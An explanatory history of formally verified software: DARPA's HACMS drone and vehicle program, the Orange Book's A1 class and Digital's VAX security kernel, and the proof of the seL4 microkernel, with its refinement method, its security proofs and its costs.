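# DARPA's HACMS program and formally verified software as a precedent for defense-funded AI assurance

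## What formal verification is, and what HACMS set out to do

High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) was a research program that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2012 to 2017. It aimed to produce software for drones, helicopters and ground vehicles that a remote attacker could not take over. The researchers mainly used formal verification, which means proving mathematically, with a machine checking the proof, that a system meets a written specification in every case covered by a mathematical model of the system. Formal verification is the most demanding part of formal methods, which include all mathematical techniques for specifying, building and checking systems. HACMS built on the work of a team in Australia that had already proved the correctness of seL4, a small operating-system kernel.

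### Testing and proving the same line of code

The Australian team's paper, *seL4*, first published in 2009, explains the difference between a test and a proof with a fragment of the programming language C, in which x, y and z are whole numbers:

`if (x < y) z = x/y else z = y/x`

The fragment divides the smaller number by the larger. Suppose a tester tries x = 4, y = 2, which runs the second branch, and then x = 8, y = 16, which runs the first. These two tests run every instruction without an error, but the fragment still divides by zero in the first branch when x = −1, y = 0, and in the second when x = 0, y = −1.

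Anyone who examines one line closely will find those two pairs. But trying every pair of 32-bit integers would take about 585 years on a machine that tried a billion pairs a second, because there are 2<sup>64</sup> of them.

A proof covers all the pairs at once because it works with conditions on x and y rather than particular values. To prove that the fragment never divides by zero, one must show that y is not zero whenever x < y, and that x is not zero whenever x ≥ y. Neither condition is always true, since y can be zero when x is negative, and x can be zero when y is zero or negative. The proof attempt fails at exactly these two faults, and the person writing it can see which inputs cause them. A fuller attempt would also find a fault that the paper leaves out. Dividing the lowest 32-bit integer, −2,147,483,648, by −1 gives a result one too large to store.

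One repair is to require that x and y both be greater than zero, which lets the proof succeed. This requirement is an assumption, meaning the proof takes it as given. If another part of the program passes in x = −1 and y = 0 anyway, the proof is still valid, but it does not cover those inputs, and the program still crashes.

The value of the proof also depends on the specification, the precise statement of what the system must or must not do. "Never divides by zero" is a weak specification. Division of whole numbers in C drops the fraction, so for positive inputs the fragment yields 1 if x and y are equal and 0 otherwise. A programmer who wanted the ratio of 8 to 16 gets 0, and the proof does not rule out that mistake. A stronger specification would define the value of z for every permitted input. The Australian team proved functional correctness for its kernel, meaning that the code does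 only what its specification allows. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and certain pieces of low-level code were correct.

Assumptions of this kind do fail. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C into machine instructions, and the French computer scientist Xavier Leroy proved its translation correct. In 2011 the programming-language researcher John Regehr reported 325 bugs that he and his colleagues had found in C compilers by feeding them random programs. Some of the bugs were in CompCert. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that these were in an input stage that the proof did not cover and in the description of the hardware, which the proof assumed was correct. Tests using six years of processor time found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages, which the proof did cover, although every other compiler had bugs there.

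### From type systems to proof assistants

Few projects need, or have the resources for, a proof of functional correctness. Fisher and colleagues arrange formal methods by how much work they take and how strong a guarantee they give, with stronger guarantees taking more work.

At the cheap end are type systems, the rules in many programming languages that stop a program from, say, treating a piece of text as a number. They run automatically on as much code as anyone can write, and they guarantee little. Static analysers examine code without running it. Facebook's analyser, Infer, checks a programmer's change in under ten minutes, and the programmer has to deal with whatever it finds before the change goes in; what it proves is only that two kinds of error are absent. Model checkers search through all the states that a model of a system can reach. Engineers at Amazon Web Services took up model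 checking because events that happen once in a million operations happen every second in a system of that size. (One of them won over his colleagues by presenting it as "exhaustively testable pseudo-code".)

A runtime monitor is a small program that watches a running system and overrides it when it is about to break a stated limit, so engineers can verify the monitor instead of the larger system. Automatic theorem provers search for proofs on their own. Proof assistants such as Isabelle/HOL require the most effort, since people write the proofs, which a small trusted core then checks. They can establish full functional correctness, but in 2017 using them took doctoral-level expertise and was limited to programs of around 100,000 lines. A 2006 study estimated that there were fewer than 5,000 formal-methods experts in the world.

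A full proof takes so much work that engineers have a reason to shrink whatever they have to prove. Every system has a trusted computing base, the parts that must work correctly for its security to hold. This always includes the kernel, because a fault there can damage any other part of the system. A microkernel such as seL4 keeps only the functions that must run with full privileges, roughly 10,000 lines of code, and moves the rest into ordinary programs. Much of HACMS relied on the microkernel also guaranteeing isolation, meaning that one component can affect or read another only through permitted channels. With that guarantee, an attacker who captures an unverified component gains control of only that component.

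By 2012 the tools had also become much faster. Many questions about programs reduce to satisfiability, the problem of whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to the variables of a long formula makes the whole formula true. Daniel Le Berre and his colleagues ran the solvers that had won an annual competition between 2002 and 2011 on the same machine. The best solver from 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 problems, and the best from 2011 took 40 seconds. Fisher and colleagues call this an improvement of two orders of magnitude, but these figures show a factor of 25. Still, by their account, DARPA had the confidence to fund the program because seL4 and CompCert already existed.

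### Why networked vehicles worried DARPA

Makers of control systems had long relied for security on isolation from networks and on the obscurity of their products. *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the final report from Rockwell Collins, the avionics company that led the HACMS work on aircraft, describes three trends that ended this. Manufacturers added network connections to devices, often after the design was finished, even though the devices had been engineered for random, independent failures rather than coordinated attacks. The software grew, and larger programs contain more flaws. Developers also began using the same commercial and open-source software that runs on ordinary computers instead of writing everything themselves, so attacks on those computers carried over to control systems.

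The public evidence came from cars. A typical car of the period held between 30 and 100 small computers. In 2010 the computer scientists Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage showed that anyone who could plug into the diagnostic port under the steering wheel could replace the software on all of them. A year later they did it in four ways without touching the car. They used an infected computer in a repair shop, the Bluetooth connection for hands-free calls, the car's built-in cellular link (which took 128 phone calls on average), and a song that played normally on a PC but let them run their own code when the car's CD player read it. Because software controlled the brakes and the accelerator, they could control those too.

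DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) Proposers' Day* (2012), a February briefing for prospective contractors, argues against copying desktop security for such machines, because virus scanners look for known attacks and a third of known vulnerabilities were in security software itself. Embedded controllers also have little computing power to spare and must meet strict deadlines. A patch may require months of re-testing, or a recall.

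DARPA wanted to keep flaws out of software from the start. Its program web page, *HACMS*, defines "high assurance" as functionally correct and satisfying appropriate safety and security properties. Under the 2012 plan, an engineer would write down what the software should do, along with its safety and security policies, and a tool called a synthesizer would produce both the code and a proof. The plan stated openly that the proof would hold only on hardware, and in surroundings, that matched their written descriptions. The researchers also developed specialized programming languages that rule out common errors, and wrote proofs alongside new code. Early in the program, its manager, Kathleen Fisher, told Seffers and Ackerman in *Software Increases Unmanned Craft Survivability* that her teams had given up on verifying old code. She also named composition as a difficulty, meaning joining two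 verified components into a verified whole without redoing all the arguments.

### Phases and vehicles

Work began in August 2012 and was divided into three 18-month phases. DARPA split the contractors into an air team and a ground team and gave each a pair of vehicles, one open and one restricted. The air team had a hobbyist's quadcopter, the ArduCopter, and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without pilots. The ground team had the LandShark, a robot for border patrol and mine clearing whose source code was available, and an American-built car.

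Many of the people who knew how to prove things about software worked at universities or abroad and could not see the inside of a military helicopter. The pairing let them take the quadcopter apart instead, show that a technique worked and publish what they did. Engineers with access to the helicopter then applied the technique there. The arrangement also left tools and code in the open, which matters when judging what the program gave to people outside defense.

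### The threat model and the red team

A security claim means little unless it specifies the attacker. HACMS assumed attackers who knew everything about a vehicle, including its design process, its architecture and all its source code, but had no physical access to it. The vehicle's security therefore could not depend on keeping these details secret. The program concentrated on remote attacks because one attacker can strike many vehicles over a wide area at once, while physical sabotage requires people on site. To keep the task manageable, the program also assumed that the hardware was correct.

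The air team narrowed the problem further, as Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018) explain in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*. They assumed that an authorized user may order anything, including a crash, so the proofs do not protect against an attacker who steals such a user's identity. They also assumed that nobody can stop an enemy from jamming a radio link, so they required only that the aircraft reject unauthorized commands and behave sensibly when the link fails. These limits are reasonable, but they exclude real attacks. Jamming, for example, can prevent users from achieving their mission, which DARPA's own briefing had counted as a successful attack.

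To find out whether the vehicles were secure in practice, DARPA hired a red team of experts to attack them. Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the team's final report, lists its members as Draper, the security firm Assured Information Security, and Oxford University. Assured Information Security did most of the attacking. Its testers studied the manuals and design documents, watched the system in normal use, and guessed where designers short of time might have cut corners. They then took the software and hardware apart and tried to break what looked weak, repeating the process as they learned more. Oxford and Draper built tools that used formal methods to search the code for flaws. Fisher, in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, adds that the red team sat in on design meetings.

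The attackers first tried the unmodified vehicles and took over all four. Fisher and colleagues say this first round took six weeks, while Seffers and Ackerman, reporting on an interview with Fisher, say a month on each vehicle. Toward the end of each phase, the builders handed over their new versions. The red team again had six weeks with the documents and source code for the air team's quadcopter. Because a drone that cannot fly is easy to secure, the testers checked whether the vehicle still did its job as well as how hard it was to break into.

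A system that survives six weeks of attacks may still fall to a more skilled attacker. But red-team testing complements a proof because it can challenge the assumptions and the specification, which the proof does not check. Draper Laboratory reports that testers in the final assessment could make a ground vehicle run into obstacles because its designers had used a poor model of how quickly it could slow down. Draper also credits the builders with unprecedented security against many important kinds of attack, and notes that the program had ruled much of communications security out of scope early on.

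### Two questions

Fisher and colleagues hoped for a "virtuous cycle" in which military buyers would start to demand proofs of correctness, contractors would learn to supply them, and the same companies would then use those skills on civilian products such as insulin pumps and pacemakers. Whether military demand produces safety science that everyone can use is an open question, both for HACMS and for defense research generally. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*, a web page with a list of tools last updated in April 2025, still presents HACMS as a proof of concept and calls for broad adoption. Eight years after the program ended, the cycle was not yet sustaining itself, even within the armed forces.

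The other question is why methods that worked on hand-written flight software work so poorly on neural networks, and how much of the difficulty better tools can remove. HACMS did not set out to verify learned systems, whose behavior comes from parameters fitted to data and not from rules written by programmers. A neural network that finds a runway in a camera image is an example. Such a network is still a program, and every multiplication in it has an exact meaning, so in principle one can prove things about it. But the proof attempt on the division fragment led straight to a faulty condition that a programmer could repair, and a network's parameters seldom contain anything comparable. Often there is no specification either, because nobody can state precisely which arrangements of pixels are a runway.

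## The Orange Book and the VAX security kernel: an earlier defense demand for proven software

The US Department of Defense had asked for proven software a generation before HACMS. In August 1983 it published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book for the color of its cover, and in 1985 it issued the definitive version. The book sorted computer systems into seven security classes, and the top class, A1, required a system's maker to prove something about its design. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, counts 76 completed evaluations between 1984 and 1998, four of which ended in an A1 rating. Some products were evaluated more than once, so there may have been fewer than four distinct A1 products.

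### Secrets on a shared computer

In the early 1960s an agency with secret data could lock its computer in a vault and run one job at a time. Time-sharing, which let many people use one machine at once from separate terminals, ended that arrangement. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command flew mostly unclassified cargo and passengers but occasionally used the same aircraft and crews for secret missions. It wanted one computer to handle both kinds of mission, even though some of the computer's users had no security clearance. In 1970 a Defense Science Board panel under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation reported that nobody could build such a system with the technology of the time.

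Two years later a second panel, under the consultant James Anderson, estimated that the Air Force was losing $100 million a year because it could not share machines in this way, and proposed an $8 million research program. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger's *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (1997), Major Roger Schell, the Air Force officer who had commissioned the study, distrusted testing. Teams of test attackers seemed to break into every system they seriously tried, even after expensive repairs. If a system did survive, the attackers might just have lacked skill or imagination.

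The Anderson panel recommended a "reference monitor", a mechanism that checks every access to data, protects itself from tampering, and is small enough to analyze completely. Schell proposed building it as a security kernel, a primitive operating system underneath the ordinary one. The MITRE Corporation, a research organization that advised the Air Force, wrote a demonstration kernel of about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions. seL4 is also small so that it can be analyzed completely.

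### A definition of secrecy that a proof could use

A proof needs a specification, and in this case the specification had to say what "secure" means. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE wrote the definition that became standard. Let L(x) be the secrecy level of x, with the levels in the order unclassified, confidential, secret, top secret. A subject is a user, or a program acting for one, and an object is something that holds data, such as a file. The core of the model is two rules:

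- A subject s may read an object o only if L(s) ≥ L(o).
- If a subject can read an object a and write to an object b at the same time, then L(b) ≥ L(a).

The first rule is familiar from paper documents, while the second addresses a danger that paper does not pose. Suppose an officer with top-secret clearance runs a text editor in which a spy has hidden instructions to copy whatever the officer opens into an unclassified file. The editor acts with the officer's clearance, so the first rule does not stop it. The system refuses the copy under the second rule, and nobody has to inspect the editor.

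Bell and LaPadula also showed that security in this sense can be proved by induction. If a system starts in a state that obeys the rules, and every operation preserves them, it can never reach a state that breaks them. An evaluator could therefore check the kernel's operations one by one instead of trying to imagine every attack.

Real systems needed exceptions to these rules. A program that controls printing has to read top-secret files and also send unclassified ones to the printer, a combination the second rule forbids. Designers had to exempt such programs as "trusted subjects", and someone then had to prove that each one was harmless. Every exemption enlarged the trusted computing base.

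Information could also leak without breaking either rule. Suppose a top-secret program and an uncleared one can both read the same unclassified file, and the system blocks writing to a file while anyone is reading it. The top-secret program opens the file to signal a 1 and leaves it alone to signal a 0. The uncleared program keeps trying to write, and learns each digit from whether its attempt fails. A proof that the kernel enforces both rules would still be valid, because the model does not treat the lock on the file as something that holds data. Specialists call this a covert channel. The builders of a kernel for IBM's System/370 computers concluded that they could slow these leaks to an acceptable rate but could not remove them.

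### The classes from D to A1

In the late 1970s Stephen Walker, who had run computer security research at DARPA before moving to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, changed the department's plan for getting secure systems. The department would stop commissioning them from contractors and rely on computer manufacturers to build security into their ordinary products, which the government would then grade. Walker wanted to put the grading center in the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, with partial funding from the Department of Commerce. Admiral Bobby Inman, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), threatened to go to the President to stop the plan, and the center opened inside the NSA instead.

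In the table, the requirements are in outline and the counts are Lipner's.

| Class | Name | Main requirement | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal protection | None | – |
| C1 | Discretionary security protection | Users can control who shares their files | 1 |
| C2 | Controlled access protection | Also auditing, and no leftover data from deleted files in new ones | 32 |
| B1 | Labeled security protection | Secrecy labels on data, and mandatory rules that users cannot waive | 28 |
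| B2 | Structured protection | A formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | Security domains | A convincing argument that the specification fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | Verified design | A demonstration, using an approved verification tool, that the specification fits the model | 4 |

For an A1 rating, a manufacturer needed a formal model of its security policy, usually Bell and LaPadula's, and a formal top-level specification, a mathematical description of what the trusted computing base does. It had to show, by a mixture of formal and informal techniques, that the specification was consistent with the model, but it did not have to prove that the program matched the specification. For the division fragment, an A1 developer would prove that the design never divides by zero and rely on testing and review to show that the C code followed the design.

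The Orange Book's planners had wanted to require more verification. In 1979, Grace Nibaldi of MITRE outlined a scheme whose upper levels required proof of the source code and analysis of the compiled program. Three drafts of the Orange Book included a class A2, for verified implementation, but the published book reduced it to a speculative section on what might lie beyond A1.

The tools were not ready for this demand. One of the few completed code proofs was for the Encrypted Packet Interface, a program of just over 4,000 lines, and used Gypsy, a verification system from the University of Texas. Judging by that project, a highly trained specialist could verify between two and six lines a day, and there were probably fewer than 200 such people. At that rate, a kernel of seL4's size, roughly 10,000 lines, would take one specialist between 7 and 20 years, even if the effort grew only in proportion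 to the length. At SRI International, a research institute in California, the team behind the Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS) wrote a 400-page specification and, after seven years, suggested that the P might stand for "potentially". A group at the University of California, Los Angeles, stopped after verifying 35 to 40 percent of a kernel for Unix.

Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who had built the theorem prover used in SRI's early work, attacked the compromise in 1985. They argued that nobody should trust a program because of its design until someone had shown that the running code implemented that design. They especially distrusted a practice they called a "travesty of mathematical proof", in which one team wrote the code while another separately wrote the specification and checked that for security. Several government projects worked this way.

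Peter Neumann of SRI defended design proofs. He argued that a proof of the code is worthless if the specification is wrong, and that the quickest benefit of formal work is to expose bad designs. Vendors also change their products so fast that by the end of an evaluation they are selling a version three or four releases newer. Neumann is right that formal work should start with the design. But the CompCert bugs of 2011, which were found only in parts the proof did not cover, suggest that Boyer and Moore were right about the risk of proving only the design.

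Even proving the design was hard. Honeywell's Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP) was the first system to earn an A1 rating. Its verifiers found the approved tools slow, hard to use and unable to process a complex specification completely, so they did many parts of the analysis by hand.

### Digital's VAX security kernel

SCOMP came from the part of Honeywell that worked on government contracts. The VAX security kernel was a better test of Walker's plan, because Digital Equipment Corporation was one of the large commercial manufacturers he hoped to persuade. During the 1980s Digital set out to build a production-quality kernel for its VAX computers that could earn an A1 rating.

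The kernel was a virtual-machine monitor, a program that divides one computer into several simulated ones, each running its own operating system. Digital already sold two operating systems for the VAX, VMS and ULTRIX-32, but adding the Orange Book's controls to them would have meant analyzing a very large body of code. With a monitor underneath, the existing systems and their applications could run without extensive changes, and security depended on the monitor keeping the simulated machines apart. An attacker who took over VMS in one machine would still have to get past the monitor to reach the data in another.

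The design required the team to change the VAX architecture to support virtual machines. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*, by Karger, Zurko and colleagues, describes work on the hardware and microcode (the processor's lowest layer of built-in instructions) as well as the software. Digital also had to guard against sabotage by its own staff, so it kept the development machine off the company's network, in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory that only the kernel group could enter.

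Digital cancelled the evaluation in 1990. Lipner attributes the decision to an insufficient market and describes the evaluation as the last high-security one by a major vendor. Mary Ellen Zurko, one of the kernel's builders, later revisited the project with Lipner and Jaeger in *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (2012). They still found the kernel's layered structure and small size instructive for people designing virtual-machine systems.

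IBM had built a version of the Xenix operating system for class B2, but gave it to a security firm that Walker had founded instead of continuing to market it.

### Did the agencies refuse to buy what they had specified?

Purchasing records give this explanation considerable support. The evaluation center had expected manufacturers to earn a C2 rating quickly, add labels to reach B1, and then build the systems it cared about, at B2 and above. By 1990, 12 evaluations had ended at C2, while only two general-purpose operating systems, SCOMP and Honeywell's Multics, had reached B2 or higher. The policy that influenced buying was a federal committee's 1987 requirement that agencies handling national security information use C2 systems. Under the slogan "C2 by '92", it directed government purchasing toward a class that required no proof.

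In 1976 the Defense Department awarded a large contract for Autodin II, a network that was to use a security kernel and formal verification. The request for proposals had not properly defined either one, and the parties ended up in court over the meaning of "formal specification". The network gained its security certification two and a half years late, and in 1982 the department cancelled it in favor of a more conventional design based on encryption.

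Agencies also appear to have specified the wrong thing. The Naval Research Laboratory tried a message system based on the Bell–LaPadula model and found it almost unusable, shortly before networked email became a routine part of work. Commercial customers, whose orders were supposed to justify the investment, did not want mandatory secrecy labels. Schaefer's *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question* notes that the Orange Book's classes explicitly applied to standalone computers, although many of the people who wrote the book thought its principles would carry over to other systems.

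The evaluations discouraged manufacturers. A draft of the Orange Book had named IBM's security product RACF as a candidate for C2, but evaluators rated it at the lower C1. Evaluators and vendors argued over the criteria in an online forum that grew to more than 2,500 entries. One evaluator there defined "security relevant" as anything "the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Vendors hired staff to write design documents that their own programmers never used.

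Lipner concludes that the government was too small a market to change how manufacturers built their products. He writes as a participant, having commented on the Orange Book before publication and later run a security program at Microsoft, but his figures support his conclusion. The US military was then the world's largest single computer customer. If it could not support a market for A1 systems, a specification without orders was unlikely to do so. The Common Criteria, an international scheme, replaced the Orange Book at the end of the 1990s, and in 2014 its American branch decided that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost.

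### What happened to the provers

On a more favorable account of the period, the research mattered more than the products. In the 1970s, government agencies responsible for secure computing gave SRI a series of grants that supported work with the Boyer–Moore prover, the design of PSOS, a method for developing systems in verified layers, and a tool for finding covert channels. (Researchers with NSA grants could not name the agency as their funder.) Computer scientists had already taken up program proof for their own reasons by 1972, but the military gave them a demanding problem and funded work on it.

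Government endorsement did not help the verification tools that received it. The evaluation center endorsed three sets: Gypsy, SRI's Hierarchical Development Methodology, and the System Development Corporation's Formal Development Methodology. Their developers had to convert them to run on Multics, the center's own time-sharing system, just as other users were moving to stand-alone machines. The endorsed tools then became subject to export controls, which limited who could use them. Walker, who had made verification the main technology effort of his program, complained bitterly to NSA management that its staff would kill the technologies they were supposed to promote.

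Boyer and Moore's prover lasted longer. Its successor, ACL2, had civilian users, including the chipmaker AMD, which applied it to the arithmetic circuits in its processors. Neumann also continued his work, and in 2010 he and Robert Watson of Cambridge University announced a new high-assurance system built on capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each give a program specific rights to a specific object. *Capabilities Revisited* (Neumann and Watson, 2010) acknowledges that general-purpose computers had made little use of capabilities until then.

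Lipner judges the research more harshly. He thinks the Orange Book diverted much of the security research community into unproductive work, including formal models of mandatory security. Separating the grants from the evaluation scheme makes the two views easier to reconcile. The grants helped produce a general-purpose prover and design ideas, including the small kernel that HACMS later relied on. The scheme directed effort toward one narrow definition of secrecy and restricted the tools.

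Some of the inheritance also came from outside American defense funding. The Australian team wrote its seL4 proofs in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that grew out of university research in Cambridge and Munich. The team proved that the code of a whole kernel matched its specification, which the Orange Book had given up requiring.

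## seL4: proving an operating-system kernel correct

On July 29, 2009, a team at NICTA, a research center with Australian government funding, finished proving that the C code of its seL4 kernel does only what its specification allows. The team used Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that lets users type "sorry" in place of a proof they want to put off. The seL4 Foundation, which now looks after the kernel, still celebrates the day the team removed the last "sorry" in its *seL4 News*.

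### What the kernel does

Ordinary programs run in a processor's user mode, where the hardware stops them from accessing memory that does not belong to them. The kernel runs in privileged mode, where those checks do not constrain it, because it sets them up. A mistake in a text editor can ruin the files it has open, but a single stray write in the kernel can change any program's memory, turn off the access checks or give an attacker control of the machine, so nobody can bound the damage in advance.

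Mainstream operating systems run to tens of millions of lines of code. In a 2026 overview, also titled *seL4*, Gernot Heiser of UNSW Sydney, one of seL4's designers, applies a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines and concludes that these systems contain thousands of faults. A microkernel is much smaller, so it has far fewer places where a fatal fault can occur. But small size alone is not enough, since commercial microkernel systems such as Green Hills' INTEGRITY have also had critical vulnerabilities.

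seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. It leaves file systems, networking and nearly all device drivers to ordinary programs, and supplies only a few basic mechanisms. A thread is a running sequence of instructions, and the kernel decides which thread runs next. An address space determines which memory a program can see. An endpoint is a meeting point through which one thread passes a message to another. Programs can reach these objects only through capabilities, the same kind of access token that Neumann and Watson chose for their system.

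Suppose program A holds a capability to send to an endpoint, and program B holds one to receive from it. A presents its capability to the kernel along with a message. The kernel checks that the capability includes the right to send, copies the message into B's message buffer and wakes B. A cannot stop B's thread or read B's memory, or even request either action, because it holds no capability that refers to that thread or memory.

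Most operating systems decide whether to allow a request by checking who made it, which leaves a loophole called the confused deputy. For example, a client might ask a privileged printing service to write its output over a file that only the service may change. The system allows the write because the request comes from the service. With capabilities, the client must give the service a capability for the file, so a client without one cannot have the file overwritten.

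seL4 also has an unusual way of managing memory. After startup it gives all free memory to the first user program and never allocates any for itself. A program that wants a new thread must give up some of its own memory for the kernel's record of that thread. No program can therefore exhaust the kernel's memory and bring down its neighbors. The arrangement also shortened the proof. The team had to show that the mechanism for handing out memory works, but not that anyone's policy for sharing it is wise.

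### Code written to be proved

The designers first wrote a prototype in Haskell, a language whose programs read much like mathematical definitions. The prototype could run real programs on a simulated processor, and the proof specialists could import it into Isabelle/HOL. The two groups changed the design together as they learned what was hard to prove. They then rewrote the prototype by hand in C to make it fast. The proof covers the C code itself, so nobody has to trust that the rewriting was done correctly.

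The seL4 team made some design decisions to simplify the proof. The kernel keeps interrupts switched off while it runs, because if a device could interrupt it between any two instructions, the proof would have to cover what might have changed at every one of those points. Most kernel calls are short enough for this, but deleting an object can take almost any length of time, so the code for long operations checks for waiting interrupts at a few chosen places. If an interrupt is waiting, the kernel leaves the operation, handles the interrupt and starts the operation again. The team also restricted the proof to a single processor core and wrote the C code without several language features, including `goto` and calls through function pointers.

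People who verify an existing program cannot make such changes freely, and they have to work out from the code what the program was supposed to do. Fisher and colleagues cite both difficulties as reasons for developing code and proof together.

The restrictions did not make the kernel slow. Fisher and colleagues report that it takes 227 processor cycles to deliver a standard message, while a comparable unverified kernel takes 206.

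### Refinement: matching every step

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification uses sets, lists and functions to describe what each operation does. When several outcomes are acceptable, it permits all of them. For instance, its scheduler may choose any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread, which does nothing.

The executable specification, which the team derived from the Haskell prototype, describes how the kernel works. In it, the scheduler keeps a queue for each priority and searches the queues for the highest-priority thread. The C code implements the same procedure with arrays, pointers and tightly packed bits.

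A lower-level description *refines* a higher-level one if every step it can take matches a step that the higher level permits. To make this exact, let s be a state of the lower-level machine and σ a state of the higher-level one, and let R(s, σ) mean that the two represent the same situation. The team had to find a relation R for which this holds at every step:

> If R(s, σ) holds and the lower machine can move from s to s′, then the higher machine can move from σ to some σ′ for which R(s′, σ′) holds.

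If the machines start in matching states, it follows by induction that every possible run of the lower one matches a permitted run of the higher one. The relation R has to be plain equality for everything visible from outside the kernel. Otherwise, choosing a relation that ignores the results could make the theorem true but worthless.

Suppose threads P and Q are ready to run, P has the higher priority, and a third thread, T, is waiting for a message. The abstract specification permits P, Q or the idle thread. The executable specification chooses P, so its step matches one that the abstract specification permits. If a bug made the C code choose T, the proof would fail. It would also fail if a bug made the C code choose Q, because the code must match the executable specification, even though the abstract one permits Q.

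The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. Someone who wants to know how the kernel behaves can therefore read the abstract specification instead of the C, but it covers only what its writers included. For example, its scheduler has no priorities, and *Making the (Software) TCB Trustworthy* (Heiser, 2019) still listed the scheduler's adherence to priorities as unproved.

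The theorem also holds when the programs running on the kernel are faulty or malicious, because the team modeled user programs as able to make any change to any memory they can access.

Most of the labor went into proving invariants, which are facts that must stay true whatever the kernel does. For example, the run queues are lists in which each entry points to the next and previous ones. To rely on those pointers, the team had to show that no kernel operation damages them, even one unrelated to scheduling. The team proved about 80 invariants, including that no two kernel objects overlap in memory. In the step from the abstract to the executable specification, invariants took 80 percent of the effort and matching steps took the other 20.

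If the assumptions hold, the kernel never reads or writes past the end of an array, follows a null pointer, divides by zero or gets stuck in a call, and attackers cannot make it run their own code. The 2009 paper *seL4* warns that this does not make the kernel "secure for all purposes", because somebody first has to define what secure means.

### Integrity, confidentiality and the compiled binary

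Over the next few years the team supplied such definitions and proved that the kernel meets them. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, a 2018 article on the HACMS aircraft, explains the results. These results start from an access-control policy, which records what each component in a system may do to the others.

Programs can pass capabilities to one another in messages, so a map that is accurate at startup might later become wrong. *Authority confinement* prevents this by ensuring that no component ever gains more authority than the policy gives it, so an engineer can check the policy just once.

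*Integrity* means that no component can change data, directly or through the kernel, unless the policy allows it. In the example of A and B, A's only authority over B is the right to send to the endpoint. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the only things A can change outside itself are B's message buffer and the state of B's thread, which goes from waiting to ready.

*Confidentiality* is harder to prove. The team had to show that what a component can observe does not depend on the state of any component that the policy forbids it to learn from. Refinement alone does not guarantee this. If a specification lets the kernel choose any of several threads, C code that chooses according to a bit of a secret key would still match the specification, yet an observer could read the key from the order in which the threads ran. The confidentiality proof also puts stricter conditions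 on system configuration than the integrity proof does.

The file lock that defeated the Bell–LaPadula rules is a covert channel through stored data. seL4's confidentiality proof rules out such channels inside the kernel, but a file server running on top of the kernel would need its own proof.

All these theorems are about C code, but processors run the compiler's output. The team's compiler, GCC, has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and its developers may read ambiguous parts of the C standard differently from the people who wrote the proof. The team therefore checks GCC's output instead of verifying GCC itself. One tool turns the C code into a set of mathematical functions, and another does the same for the machine code, using a formal description of the processor's instructions. Automatic solvers then show that the two sets agree. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4,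 says this works if the compiler optimizes the code only moderately. Where the check succeeds, users no longer have to assume the compiler is correct.

### What the proof cost and what it found

Writing the abstract specification, the Haskell prototype and the C code took about 2.5 person-years. The proof took about 20 person-years, 11 of them on seL4 itself and nine on tools, libraries and a model of the C language that other projects could reuse. The team estimated that proving a similar kernel with the same methods would take six person-years. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for every line of C. Klein writes in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* that no member of the team could keep all of it in their head.

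According to Heiser's 2019 figures, the step from the abstract to the executable specification took about eight of the 11 person-years, and the step from the executable specification to C took three. During the first step, the team made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one. About half of these changes fixed design faults, such as a missing check on input from a user program, and the rest made the proof easier.

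The step down to C uncovered another 160 bugs, 16 of which had also been found by testing, early use and static analysis. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification, or places someone had forgotten to update, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

This is good evidence that a proof finds bugs that ordinary checking misses, but weaker evidence of how many a determined testing campaign would have missed, because the code was new. It had 160 bugs in 8,700 lines, or about 18 per 1,000, far above the one to three in Heiser's rule of thumb, and more testing would probably have found more than 16 of them.

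Later sources give different totals because the proof kept growing and people count different things. Klein's figure of 25 person-years includes exploratory work and models that the team didn't use in the final proof. In June 2016, with the security proofs added, *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff*, a blog post, gave a total of a quarter of a million lines. Fisher and colleagues gave 480,000 in 2017. A year's growth alone can't explain that increase, so they may have counted material that the blog post left out. They also paired the 480,000 lines with the original 11 person-years, although that effort had produced a proof less than half as long. Heiser's 2026 overview puts the current total at well over a million lines.

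Klein calculates that the proof cost $700 per line of kernel code for all 25 person-years, or less than $350 for the 12 he attributes to the kernel itself. At the lower rate, the total was about $3 million. For comparison, he quotes $1,000 a line for EAL6, the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, the scheme that succeeded the Orange Book. An EAL6 evaluation requires formal work only on the design, and people then connect the design to the code by testing and inspection, much as they did for an A1 rating.

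Klein concedes that the comparison is not entirely fair. A Common Criteria evaluation mostly concerns security properties rather than full correctness, and verification is only part of what the money pays for. The 2016 blog post makes a broader comparison, putting seL4's design, code and proof together at under $400 a line, against a Green Hills estimate of about $1,000 for its own high-assurance kernel. That estimate was about ten years old and included evaluation and certification, which the seL4 figure does not. These figures suggest that a small kernel with a full proof need not cost more than one with the strongest conventional assurance. An ordinary research kernel with no assurance cost a third to half as much as seL4.

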